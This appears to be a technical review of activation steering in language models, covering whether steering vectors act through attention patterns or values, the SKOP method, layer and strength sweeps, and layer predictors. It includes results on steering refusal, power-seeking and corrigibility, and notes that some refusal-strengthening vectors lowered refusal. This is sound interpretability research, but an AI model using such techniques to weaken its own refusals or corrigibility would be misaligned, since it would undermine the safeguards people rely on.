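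$$c_j = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_j + \lambda s)}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream without the direct addition, $\gamma$ is the normalisation's learned scale (multiplied entry by entry), and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The product $(s \odot \gamma)W_V W_O$ is the head's steering value vector. Its direction depends only on the added vector and the model's weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

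The attention weights affect this second term only through the sum in brackets, which is a weighted average of the $c_j$. If all tokens have the same RMS, this average is the same whatever the weights are. This may largely explain why freezing the weights causes only a small loss, although Cheng and colleagues don't make this argument.

Attention matters more when the tokens differ in RMS. Suppose one token has an RMS of 10 and the others an RMS of 1. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the high-RMS token multiplies the steering value vector by 0.19. If its attention to that token falls to 50%, the factor rises to 0.55. If only one token receives the steering vector, the factor is proportional to the attention that token gets. The refusal result is therefore weak evidence about single-token injections such as those Zou and colleagues used.

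The intervention in the third row of the table subtracts the steering value vector, which removes the second term of the formula, but the $c_j$ in the first term still shrink the original content.

To interpret these vectors, Cheng and colleagues projected them onto the vocabulary. One Gemma vector, trained to make refusals more likely, gave apparently meaningless tokens when projected directly. But its steering value vectors gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding" in one head and "integrity" and "honesty" in another. The head that gave "prohibition" also gave words close to "forbidden" for the other two Gemma vectors they tested. They picked these words by hand from the top 20 tokens, and the full lists contain a lot of noise, including fragments of computer code. I would treat the projections as hints about what a head writes, and rely on the removal test for evidence that the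 head matters.

The steering value vector of one Gemma head pointed away from words about harm, so the head was removing a concept that other heads were adding.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues then mapped the connections that carry the effect. A connection runs from the output of one head or MLP to the input of a later component, and a head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. They kept the steered response fixed and looked at the positions where the steered and unsteered models preferred different next tokens. For each connection, they multiplied the change in the earlier component's output by a gradient that measures how much the later component's input affects the preference for the steered token. They averaged this gradient over ten steering strengths, up to full strength.

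The strongest connections rarely ended at queries or keys. The table gives their endpoints for the main vector in each model.

| Input that the connection feeds | Gemma, top 100 (%) | Llama, top 1,000 (%) | Qwen, top 1,500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Keys | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Values | 16.0 | 31.9 | 24.0 |
| MLPs | 50.0 | 52.8 | 56.0 |
| Final output | 34.0 | 7.8 | 14.2 |

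MLPs receive about half of these connections in every model, so "through the values" describes only the part of the effect that runs through attention. Cheng and colleagues did not study the MLPs closely.

To find out how many connections the effect needs, they steered the model while holding all the connections outside a chosen circuit $C$ at their unsteered state. They measured how much of the preference for the steered tokens remained:

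$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the average preference, $M$ is the whole steered model and $\emptyset$ is the unsteered one. About 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough for a faithfulness of 0.85. Queries receive 35% of the connections in Llama's larger set and 37% in Qwen's, compared with 58% and 65% of all possible connections in the two models.

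The experiments in Gemma and Llama compared three vectors: a difference between mean activations, a vector trained to predict the desired responses, and a vector trained to prefer those responses over undesired ones. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. All three vectors were added at the same layer, so these results don't show whether a vector added elsewhere would use the same connections.

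### When attention is the only route

When a vector is added to the queries, the result of the freezing test can be derived algebraically without running it. The vector affects the output only through the attention weights, so restoring the unsteered weights in every edited head restores the unsteered output exactly.

When Luo and colleagues removed directions in the attention keys that held just 20% of the variance, most of the steering effect disappeared and performance on ordinary tasks recovered. The attention shift had therefore produced both the intended behaviour and the damage to ordinary tasks.

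They call this shift attention rerouting, and traced the damage to one form of it. For each head, the focus tokens are the smallest set that together receives 80% of the attention without steering, and all the others are tail tokens. The measure of lost focus is the change in the total weight on the focus tokens $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\Delta M = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{H}} \alpha'_{ij} - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{H}} \alpha_{ij}$$

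In the three-token example, A alone has 66.5% of the attention, so the focus set is A and B, with 91.0%. The added vector lowers their total to 54.8%, which makes $\Delta M$ −0.362. A different vector could change the scores by −0.5, +0.9 and 0, which would make the weights 0.368, 0.549 and 0.082. B would then have more attention than A, but $\Delta M$ would be only +0.008, because almost all of the shift is within the focus set.

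Luo and colleagues added a power-seeking vector to the queries of Llama 3.1 8B at a strength of 4 and measured $\Delta M$ for every head and generation step on ordinary tasks. The focus tokens lost at least 0.10 of the attention in 31% of cases, and at least 0.25 in 10%. At a strength of 5, accuracy on 100 maths problems fell from 75% to 53%. In 11% of its answers, the steered model wrongly claimed that the problem lacked necessary information.

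### How SKOP protects the focus tokens

Their method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), is meant to keep the useful shifts and remove those that move attention from focus tokens to tail tokens. It has three steps.

**Find the key differences.** Luo and colleagues run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples. For each head they pair focus tokens $a$ with tail tokens $b$ and average the products of their key differences:

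$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[(k_a - k_b)(k_a - k_b)^{\top}\right]$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ can be used to predict how much a query vector $r$ will disturb the gaps between focus and tail scores. The average squared change in a gap is $\lambda^2\, r^{\top}\Sigma\, r / d_h$.

This step removes the main directions of $\Sigma$ from the steering vector $r$. The columns of the matrix $U$ are the top eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, enough to cover 90% of the sum of its eigenvalues. The new steering vector is $\tilde r = (I - UU^{\top})\,r$.

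They rank heads by $r^{\top}\Sigma\, r/\lVert r \rVert^2$, which estimates how much a vector of fixed length would disturb attention. The top 20%, which they call risk heads, get the new vector, and the other heads keep the original.

The next table compares SKOP with vectors added at three places in Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the average score on instruction following, science questions, common sense and maths.

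| Vector added to | Power-seeking (1–4) | Corrigibility (1–4) | True and informative (%) | Ordinary tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.83 | 1.94 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Queries | 2.55 | 3.22 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Queries, with SKOP | 2.51 | 3.19 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| Attention input | 2.91 | 3.01 | 81.6 | 16.9 |
| Residual stream | 2.49 | 2.79 | 76.8 | 20.3 |

Luo and colleagues summarise their method as keeping over 95% of the steering, with a loss on ordinary tasks 5 to 7 times smaller than with plain query steering. The averages in their tables show a loss 8 times smaller for Llama and 4.6 times smaller for Gemma 2 9B.

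How much of the steering effect SKOP keeps is less certain for Gemma, because plain query steering has two different scores for power-seeking. It scores 1.93 in the main comparison, below SKOP's 2.25, but 2.61 in a separate test of SKOP's settings. The unsteered model scores 1.62, so if the 2.61 is used, SKOP keeps only 64% of the gain from plain steering.

SKOP also reduced the loss of focus. The share of cases with a loss of at least 0.10 fell from 31% to 10%, and the share with a loss of at least 0.25 fell from 10% to 1%. On the maths problems, accuracy was 70% and false claims of missing information fell to 1%. The power-seeking score barely changed (2.43, compared with 2.50).

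### Does losing focus cause the damage?

The most direct evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who split the vector into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes, then steered only the risk heads with one part or the other. "Ordinary tasks" here means common sense and maths.

| Vector in the risk heads | True and informative (%) | Ordinary tasks (%) | Focus loss of at least 0.10 (% of cases) |
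|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8 |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4 |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5 |

The kept part gives 88% of the full vector's gain and does 21% of its damage. At equal length, the removed part steers almost as well but does much more damage, so the benefit doesn't come from weakening the vector.

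However, SKOP can't fully separate focus-to-tail shifts from the rest. If a vector changed all the focus and tail scores by the same amount, it would have no effect on attention. The method steers only because it leaves some of the key differences untouched. Luo and colleagues suspect that the remaining effect comes mainly from shifts among the focus tokens, but they haven't tested this separately.

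Much of the steering effect also comes from heads that SKOP doesn't modify. With all heads steered at a strength of 4, SKOP raised the truthfulness score by 18.0 points. Steering every head except the risk heads still raised it by 12.1 points. This simpler method scored 56.6% on common sense and maths, compared with 62.6% for SKOP and 29.3% for plain steering.

### Steering in long prompts

A long prompt is a harder test because the model has to find a few relevant tokens among thousands. Luo and colleagues hid a fact in long texts and asked Llama 3.1 8B to retrieve it. They also steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks.

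| Measure and method | 1K tokens (%) | 4K tokens (%) | 16K tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieved, no steering | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Fact retrieved, query steering | 99.5 | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Fact retrieved, SKOP | 99.8 | 95.0 | 88.2 |
| Quotation marks used, query steering | 88.5 | 65.5 | 36.4 |
| Quotation marks used, SKOP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 71.6 |

At 1,000 tokens, plain query steering does little harm to retrieval and produces the format slightly more often than SKOP. By 16,000 tokens, it is clearly worse than SKOP on both measures. A steering method tested only on short prompts may therefore look safer than it is. This test covers one model and one formatting instruction.

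### Why the two findings need not conflict

The refusal study found that steering hardly needs changes in attention patterns, while the query study found that it depends on them completely. The most likely explanation is that the studies applied their vectors at different places. A vector in the residual stream can act through values, MLPs and the final output, so it can still work when attention patterns are fixed, but a query vector can act only by changing those patterns. This is an inference, because the studies also used different behaviours and models, and one steered from a single layer while the other edited every layer.

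In their paper, Luo and colleagues call rerouting a primary cause of damage only for query-space steering, though their abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site makes the claim about activation steering in general. Residual-stream steering did even more damage in their comparison, but they did not measure how much of that damage came from attention.

The location of an edit may not by itself determine whether its effect runs through attention patterns or through values. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, studied looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. They fine-tuned one, Ouro-2.6B, on puzzles in which a letter passes from person to person and the model must identify who holds it after a given number of transfers. They then froze the model and trained a linear map that changes the residual stream between loops.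 On 256 puzzles with eight transfers, the model got none right without the map and 251 with it.

Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers. Copying unsteered patterns into the steered run gave none, as did copying only the steered values into the unsteered run. In this experiment, the edit to the residual stream worked almost entirely by changing attention patterns.

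Two differences from the refusal study could explain this. The map adds a different vector at each token, so the shifts in the keys don't cancel. The puzzle also requires the model to find one particular entry in the text, whereas a refusal can depend on a signal that is the same at every token.

Wu and colleagues also ran a test whose predicted result couldn't easily come from damage to the model. In one text, person C passes the letter to D. In a second text, C passes it to E, but the question about that text follows another chain, which ends with B. If attention patterns determine where heads read, copying the patterns from the first run into the second should produce E, which neither run would produce without the copying. Ouro output E in 71.1% of cases. When they copied the heads' whole outputs instead, it output D in 93.8%.

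To test whether the place of the edit explains the difference, an experimenter would steer one behaviour in one model at one layer, adding the vector to the residual stream, the attention input, the queries and the values in turn. The strength of each edit should be set so that all four have the same effect before the attention patterns are frozen, which makes the losses from freezing comparable. If the explanation is right, freezing the patterns should remove all of the query vector's effect but little of the residual-stream vector's. Repeating the comparison on refusal and on a retrieval task would show how much the behaviour matters.

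The same experiment could test whether freezing the attention weights keeps the steering while preventing part of the damage. This might work if a residual-stream vector shifts attention but can steer the model without doing so. Cheng and colleagues measured only refusals in their frozen runs, so this remains untested. Freezing would also be slow, since each token requires two runs of the model.

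### How to report the test

A report should first state the model, the location and layer of the edit, the tokens edited and the strength of the edit. It should also say which layers the experimenter froze, because if only the edited layer is frozen, attention in later layers can still change. It should then give the three results used to tell whether the effect runs through attention patterns or through values.

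**Effect kept with patterns frozen.** If $b$ is the rate of the target behaviour, the share kept is

$$\frac{b_{\text{frozen}} - b_{\text{unsteered}}}{b_{\text{steered}} - b_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

For example, Llama 3.2 3B answered 100% of harmless requests without steering, 3% with steering, and 14% with steering and frozen attention patterns. Steering lowered the answer rate by 97 percentage points without freezing and by 86 with it, so 89% of the effect remained.

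The same formula gives the **effect kept with values frozen**. Llama answered 99% of harmless requests in this run, so only about 1% of the effect remained. A fluency score should accompany this figure and the previous one.

**Attention lost on needed tokens** is $\Delta M$ from the fully steered run, reported as the share of heads and steps that lose more than a stated amount. Luo and colleagues choose the tokens by attention weight alone, so in many heads the focus set will include the first token, which often acts as an attention sink. A second figure should cover only tokens that the answer clearly depends on, such as the price in a maths problem.

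## Choosing the layer and the strength of an injection

The result of a freezing test applies to one layer and one strength, and the balance between attention patterns and values could differ at another layer. Experimenters usually choose both settings with a sweep, trying many layers and strengths and comparing the model's answers.

The studies below score behaviour and don't measure attention, so the layer where a vector steers best may not be the one where it shifts attention most. A study of attention should also record it during the sweep, for instance with the measure $\Delta M$ from the previous section.

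### How to run a sweep

1. Divide the examples into three sets: one for building the vectors, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test.
2. Build a vector at every layer, and measure the typical length of the residual stream there.
3. Inject each layer's vector at several relative strengths, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, in both directions. Score the target behaviour.
4. At the promising settings, score an unrelated ability, such as answering science questions. Discard any setting that loses more than a limit fixed in advance.
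5. Pick the best remaining setting and test it once, on the third set of examples and on new ability questions.
6. Repeat the final test with random vectors of the same length.

Testing both directions matters because a vector can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) added vectors meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests. At the layers they tested in Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate fell from 78% to between 36% and 44%.

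In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used a similar procedure on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. Each vector was the mean difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Each test question had two possible answers, and the score was the probability of the one that shows the behaviour.

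To save time, Raj first tried every layer at coefficients of −1 and +1, then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. In a 32-layer model, this takes 119 settings, compared with 257 for trying all nine coefficients in every layer. Raj chose the layer by behaviour alone and checked other abilities only when choosing the coefficient, so this method could not select a layer that steers slightly less but does much less damage.

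### Why the raw coefficient misleads

The coefficient $\alpha$ multiplies the vector, but its effect also depends on the length of the vector and the length of the stream. Relative strength combines all three:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v_\ell \rVert}{r_\ell}$$

where $v_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $r_\ell$ is the average length of the unsteered residual stream there.

Suppose the residual stream has a typical length of 80 at layer 22 and 200 at layer 24. If the software scales the injected vector to the stream's length, a coefficient of 0.2 adds a vector of length 16 at layer 22 and 40 at layer 24. The second vector is 2.5 times longer, but the relative strength is 0.2 at both layers. If the software instead adds a vector of length 16 at both layers, the relative strength falls from 0.2 at layer 22 to 0.08 at layer 24, so a weaker effect at layer 24 would be poor evidence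 that the layer is less responsive.

The first token's stream can be far longer than the rest, which inflates the average stream length. If 99 tokens have a length of 50 and the first has a length of 5,000, the average is 99.5. A nominal relative strength of 0.2 would then be about 0.4 at the other 99 tokens. Using the median or leaving out the first token avoids this problem.

Coefficients alone are therefore hard to interpret. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Their vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many directions, called features. In Gemma 2 2B, 12% of the features failed to produce this increase at layer 20 with any coefficient up to 20, and 27% failed at layer 22. At layer 24, the text broke down too often for this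 measurement. In Gemma 2 9B, the failure rate was 3% at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36.

*Look Before You Steer* interprets this to mean that steering is more expensive at deeper layers. Separating the effect of depth from that of strength would require repeating the comparison at equal relative strengths.

Raj's search for the best layer has a similar weakness. It compared layers at equal coefficients, so a layer could score best partly because its vector was longer relative to the stream. A separate test avoided this problem by fixing the relative strength at 0.2. Raj steered one behaviour and measured the average change in the other six, at seven depths from 0.25 to 0.75. The change was about 0.036 near a depth of 0.42 and only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths, so depth matters even at equal relative strength. But this test measured side effects, which peaked close to where three of the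 four models steered best.

Relative strength does not fully determine the effect either. Azizi and colleagues calculated how sharply a model's output responds to small changes of the steering vector in different directions, then removed the 15 most sensitive directions from the vector. This usually removed only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so its relative strength hardly changed. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the edit shrank the gap between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four. The edited vectors also steered better in all 25 tests with generated text.

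### Which layers worked best

The table lists the layers Raj selected, counted from zero. The relative depths are slightly higher than elsewhere because Raj divides by the index of the last layer, which is 31 in a 32-layer model.

| Model | Layers in the model | Selected layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
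| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Within each model, injections worked in the same narrow band of layers for all seven behaviours. The effective depth varied more between models, so a depth that works in Llama is a poor guess for Qwen.

Azizi and colleagues found that the best layer varied more between behaviours. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using only the part of each vector to which the output is least sensitive. Vectors for positive sentiment worked best in the middle to late layers, and those for honest disagreement with the user in the middle layers. For toxicity and refusal, the best layer depended on the model. These results are much coarser than Raj's because they cover only three layers per model.

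The best layer can depend even more on the task than on the model. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected concepts into Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Detection peaked about two thirds of the way through the model. An earlier layer worked best in a second test, which measured whether a model would accept words inserted into its answer as its own.

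Zou and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results by injecting at layers 0 to 3. Their models had to locate an injection at a single word, so the injection had to come early enough for its effects to reach the router heads in later layers. Lindsey kept the vector in place while the model answered, so later heads didn't have to retrieve it from one earlier word.

A layer sweep tests the vectors as well as the layers. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studies vectors that replace the worked examples in a prompt. Earlier methods extracted these vectors from a model's activations, and the vectors often worked only at certain layers. The paper trains them directly instead, and the trained vectors work at any layer. A poor result at one layer may therefore mean that the extraction method produced a bad vector there.

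Early and late task vectors work differently, however. Later layers mostly rotate an early vector towards directions that raise the scores of the relevant answers, whereas they mostly change the length of a late one. Both kinds act mainly through the heads' OV circuits, which agrees with the refusal results in the previous section.

### Do the chosen settings hold up?

Raj fixed each layer and coefficient before testing them on new questions. The behavioural gains averaged 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones. Random vectors of the same length produced an average gain of 0.001.

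Keeping other abilities intact was harder. Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the drop in scores on three tests of knowledge, science and common sense. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, the search picked the strongest setting within the limit, or no steering if no setting qualified.

| Allowed loss (points) | Combinations with a usable setting | Passed both tests on new questions |
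|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss.

Not all of these failures show real damage. Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, not just the measured loss, to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes 4% of a model's answers on 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same on average, but the confidence interval extends about 1 point in each direction. This harmless edit would fail a 1-point limit about half the time, so testing against such a strict limit requires far more questions.

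An injection that passes these tests can still harm abilities they don't measure. At the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, though that test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average. The loss in prediction tended to be larger for injections with greater relative strength (rank correlation 0.82).

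The type of question also matters. Raj had the models write free answers under the same settings, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only flattery both increased and decreased as intended, so a sweep for a chatbot should include free-form answers, at least for the last few candidate settings.

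### Predicting the layer without a sweep

Generating and judging answers at every setting takes a lot of compute, so several methods use the activations that the vectors were built from to estimate which layers will work well.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure how well the individual contrast vectors agree. A contrast vector is the difference between the activations for a prompt that encourages a behaviour and one that discourages it. They take it at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. With 5 prompt pairs and 100 questions, there are $N = 500$ vectors per layer. After scaling each to length 1, they average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

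$$A(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j$$

A high value means that the behaviour has a consistent direction at that layer.

They still ran a search, but only over the 15 layers with the highest agreement. They tested 20 concepts in each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The search took an average of 8.2 trials to reach 95% of its best score, compared with 13.7 when it covered every layer, and the final scores were almost the same. The method narrows the search a lot in the 80-layer Llama model, but much less in Gemma 2 2B, where 15 layers are more than half the network.

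The restriction noticeably lowered the final score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. This happened mainly when the last prompt token and the answer tokens gave different patterns of agreement across layers. An experimenter can check whether the patterns differ before steering, and search more layers if they do.

Some concepts are hard to steer even in the right layers. Robertson and colleagues found that search took longer, and the best score was lower, when contrast vectors for the same question agreed but those for different questions pointed in different directions. The average of such vectors may fit none of the questions well.

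TopoSteer (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, *TOPOSTEER*, 2026) chooses layers without test runs. At each layer, it treats the contrast vectors as points and measures the shortest network of straight lines that connects them all. For three points that form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, the network uses the two shorter sides and has length 7. The method steers at the layers with the longest networks, where the contrast vectors vary most. Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier predictors miss this variation because they ignore differences in the vectors' lengths.

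Their results do not support this argument well. They tested two versions of TopoSteer on six personality questionnaires in five models, steering one, two or three layers. They report in their summary that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator, an earlier predictor, in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four. According to their table, those numbers belong to a version that first scales every contrast vector to length 1, which discards the differences in length. The main version won seven comparisons, tied one and lost seven.

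The largest gains also come from the unit-length version. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering three layers with this version raised the average probability of the intended answer from 64.3% to 79.7%, while the main version lowered it to 61.1%.

The unit-length version also conflicts with the predictor of Robertson and colleagues, which favours layers where the directions agree. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so vectors that agree are close together and usually give a short network. The unit-length version therefore tends to favour layers where the directions differ.

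The type of data may explain part of this. Nguyen and colleagues recorded activations after adding "Yes" or "No" to each question. The intended answer was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so the contrast vectors formed two groups according to the answer word. The spread at a layer partly measures the distance between these groups. It is unclear whether the method would choose the same layers for free-form answers.

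Choosing a layer by how well it separates the two kinds of example also gives mixed results. When Nguyen and colleagues chose a single layer this way, it did worse than a random layer in three of the five models.

Using a predictor may also save little time. W2S-Multi, which learns from steered test runs, averaged 81.3% across the models and tasks tested, compared with 78.9% for the main version of TopoSteer. It took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks, while TopoSteer took 8.4. When scoring a trial only requires reading off the probability of "Yes", running the sweep is probably worth the extra minutes. Predictors are more useful when each trial requires long answers and a judge model, and the safest way to use them is to narrow the search.

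### A different layer for each prompt

One fixed layer may not suit every prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this on 13 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers). For each prompt and layer, the paper applies seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and records the difference in log-probability between the intended answer and the opposite one. It measures steerability as the slope of this difference against the coefficient. A slope of 1.26 means raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 3.5.

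The best layer for a single prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Using each prompt's own best layer raised the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are an upper limit, because finding that layer requires knowing the intended answer.

W2S predicts the layer from the text of the prompt. The method uses a sweep to find the best layer for each training prompt, then trains a small network to predict that layer from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

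| Model | Slope, fixed layer | Slope, predicted layer | Prompts steered the right way, fixed (%) | Prompts steered the right way, predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 75.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 83.3 | 85.4 |

The slope rose by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, much less than the upper limits. The network often did not choose the best layer, but the second or third best could still beat the fixed one. The improvement also held on average when Gadgil and colleagues added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompts, although they had trained the network without it.

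W2S, which chooses a layer for each prompt, requires no more test runs than choosing a fixed layer by a full sweep, since both need results from every layer. It adds a short training run and less than a second per prompt. In a study of mechanisms, however, changing the layer with each prompt makes it harder to tell which heads the vector affects.

### One layer or several?

Steering at more layers often changes behaviour more, but most comparisons also increase the total strength. Vectors injected at different layers add up in the residual stream. Suppose someone adds a vector of length 10 at each of two neighbouring layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between them. If nothing in between changes the first vector, the sum has a length of about 19.5. For a fair comparison with a single injection of length 10, each vector should be about half as long.

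Nguyen and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 at every selected layer, so the total push was much larger when they steered three layers. The table gives the average probability of the intended answer for the main version of TopoSteer.

| Model | No steering (%) | One layer (%) | Two layers (%) | Three layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 72.8 | 81.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
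| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 64.9 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 83.7 |

Injecting at a second layer helped Llama-3B a lot. In the two larger Qwen models, all the changes are about a point or less, which is too small to rank the options with 100 test questions per task. Qwen-3B got worse with more layers here but better with more layers in the unit-length version, which used different layers. So the choice of layers can matter more than the number of layers.

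The first injection also changes the activations that later vectors act on. Nguyen and colleagues tried to allow for this by choosing one layer at a time and rebuilding the vectors with the earlier injections in place. This did not help consistently. Steering three layers of Llama-8B, for example, gave 85.6% with rebuilt vectors and 85.9% without rebuilding.

Gadgil and colleagues found that the best number of layers depends on the type of vector. On multiple-choice questions, CAA vectors worked best at the top two predicted layers, while vectors computed separately for each prompt worked best at one. In free-form answers, two or three layers generally did better than one. They too applied a full-strength vector at each chosen layer.

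Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive a different kind of vector from fine-tuning. They fine-tune a model to show a behaviour, which changes its weights. They then calculate how the residual stream would begin to change if they applied a small fraction of those weight changes, and use the average change as the steering vector. This gives a vector for every layer with changed weights, so the method can steer many layers at once.

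Their main comparison still uses a single layer, because the other methods degraded the output when applied at too many layers. They trained the models to use analogies, bullet points and archaic language, alone and in combination. A classifier then measured how often the answers showed the requested styles.

| Model | First-order steering (%) | CAA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 24.5 |
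| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0 | 26.2 |

Kunda and colleagues chose the layer by how well it separated examples with and without each style, not by testing how well steering worked at each layer. Since a similar rule did worse than chance in three of Nguyen and colleagues' models, this layer may not have been the best one for CAA or the other baselines. The scores measure only style, so they do not show whether the answers were still correct.

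Applying the weight changes in all layers gave an average of 79.9% across the three models, compared with 46.4% for first-order vectors at one layer. Some of this gap may come from using one layer instead of all of them, and some from the vector being a cruder edit, since it adds the same amount to every prompt while a weight change can respond differently to each one. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could apply the weight changes at that one layer only, and then compare vectors at one layer and at all layers at equal total strength.

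## Whether an edit survives the later layers

A sweep shows which layer and strength change the answer most, but not what happens between the edit and the answer. A vector added at layer 8 of a 32-layer model still has to pass through more than 20 layers, and each can cancel part of it, change its direction or pass it on to other tokens. The added direction may fade while attention stays shifted, and the answer may stay changed after both effects have disappeared, so an experimenter has to measure the direction, the attention and the answer separately.

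### What remains of the added vector

The measurement compares two runs on the same text, one with the vector and one without. Suppose the experimenter adds a vector $s$, with its strength included, after layer $k$. After a later layer $\ell$, the two residual streams at the edited token differ by

$$\Delta x^{\ell} = s + \sum_{n=k+1}^{\ell} \left(\Delta a^{n} + \Delta m^{n}\right)$$

where $\Delta a^n$ and $\Delta m^n$ are the changes in what the attention block and the MLP of layer $n$ write. If they wrote the same as before, the whole vector would still be there at the end. The share that remains is

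$$p_\ell = \frac{\Delta x^{\ell} \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}$$

A share of 1 means the later layers left the direction unchanged, and 0 means they cancelled it. A negative share means they overcorrected.

*Detecting the Disturbance* measured a similar projection in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it decayed exponentially after the injection. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams also returned towards 1. The paper takes both results as evidence that the network actively removes the disturbance.

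Only the projection supports that conclusion, because the residual stream usually gets longer with depth, which alone raises the cosine similarity. For example, if an edit adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 40, the cosine similarity between the original and edited streams is 0.970. If the original stream grows to length 200 and nothing cancels the vector, the similarity rises to 0.999.

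In this example, the whole vector remains, but growth still lowers its relative strength from 0.25 to 0.05. The share $p_\ell$ and the relative strength therefore measure different things, and a report should give both.

A low share also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since it may have moved to another direction or token. In Zou and colleagues' single-word injections, for example, the heads that determined the answer attended to the token after the injected one.

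### How long attention stays shifted

*Detecting the Disturbance* also tracked the shift in attention through the network. The prompt contained five sentences, and the researchers added a vector of length 6 to the tokens of one of them at layer 2. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they recorded which sentence gained the most attention from the last token. A sentence picked at random would be the one with the added vector 20% of the time.

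All 32 heads in layer 3 picked the injected sentence in every trial. Only the injected tokens' scores have changed in that layer, so a head picks the injected sentence exactly when that sentence gains attention.

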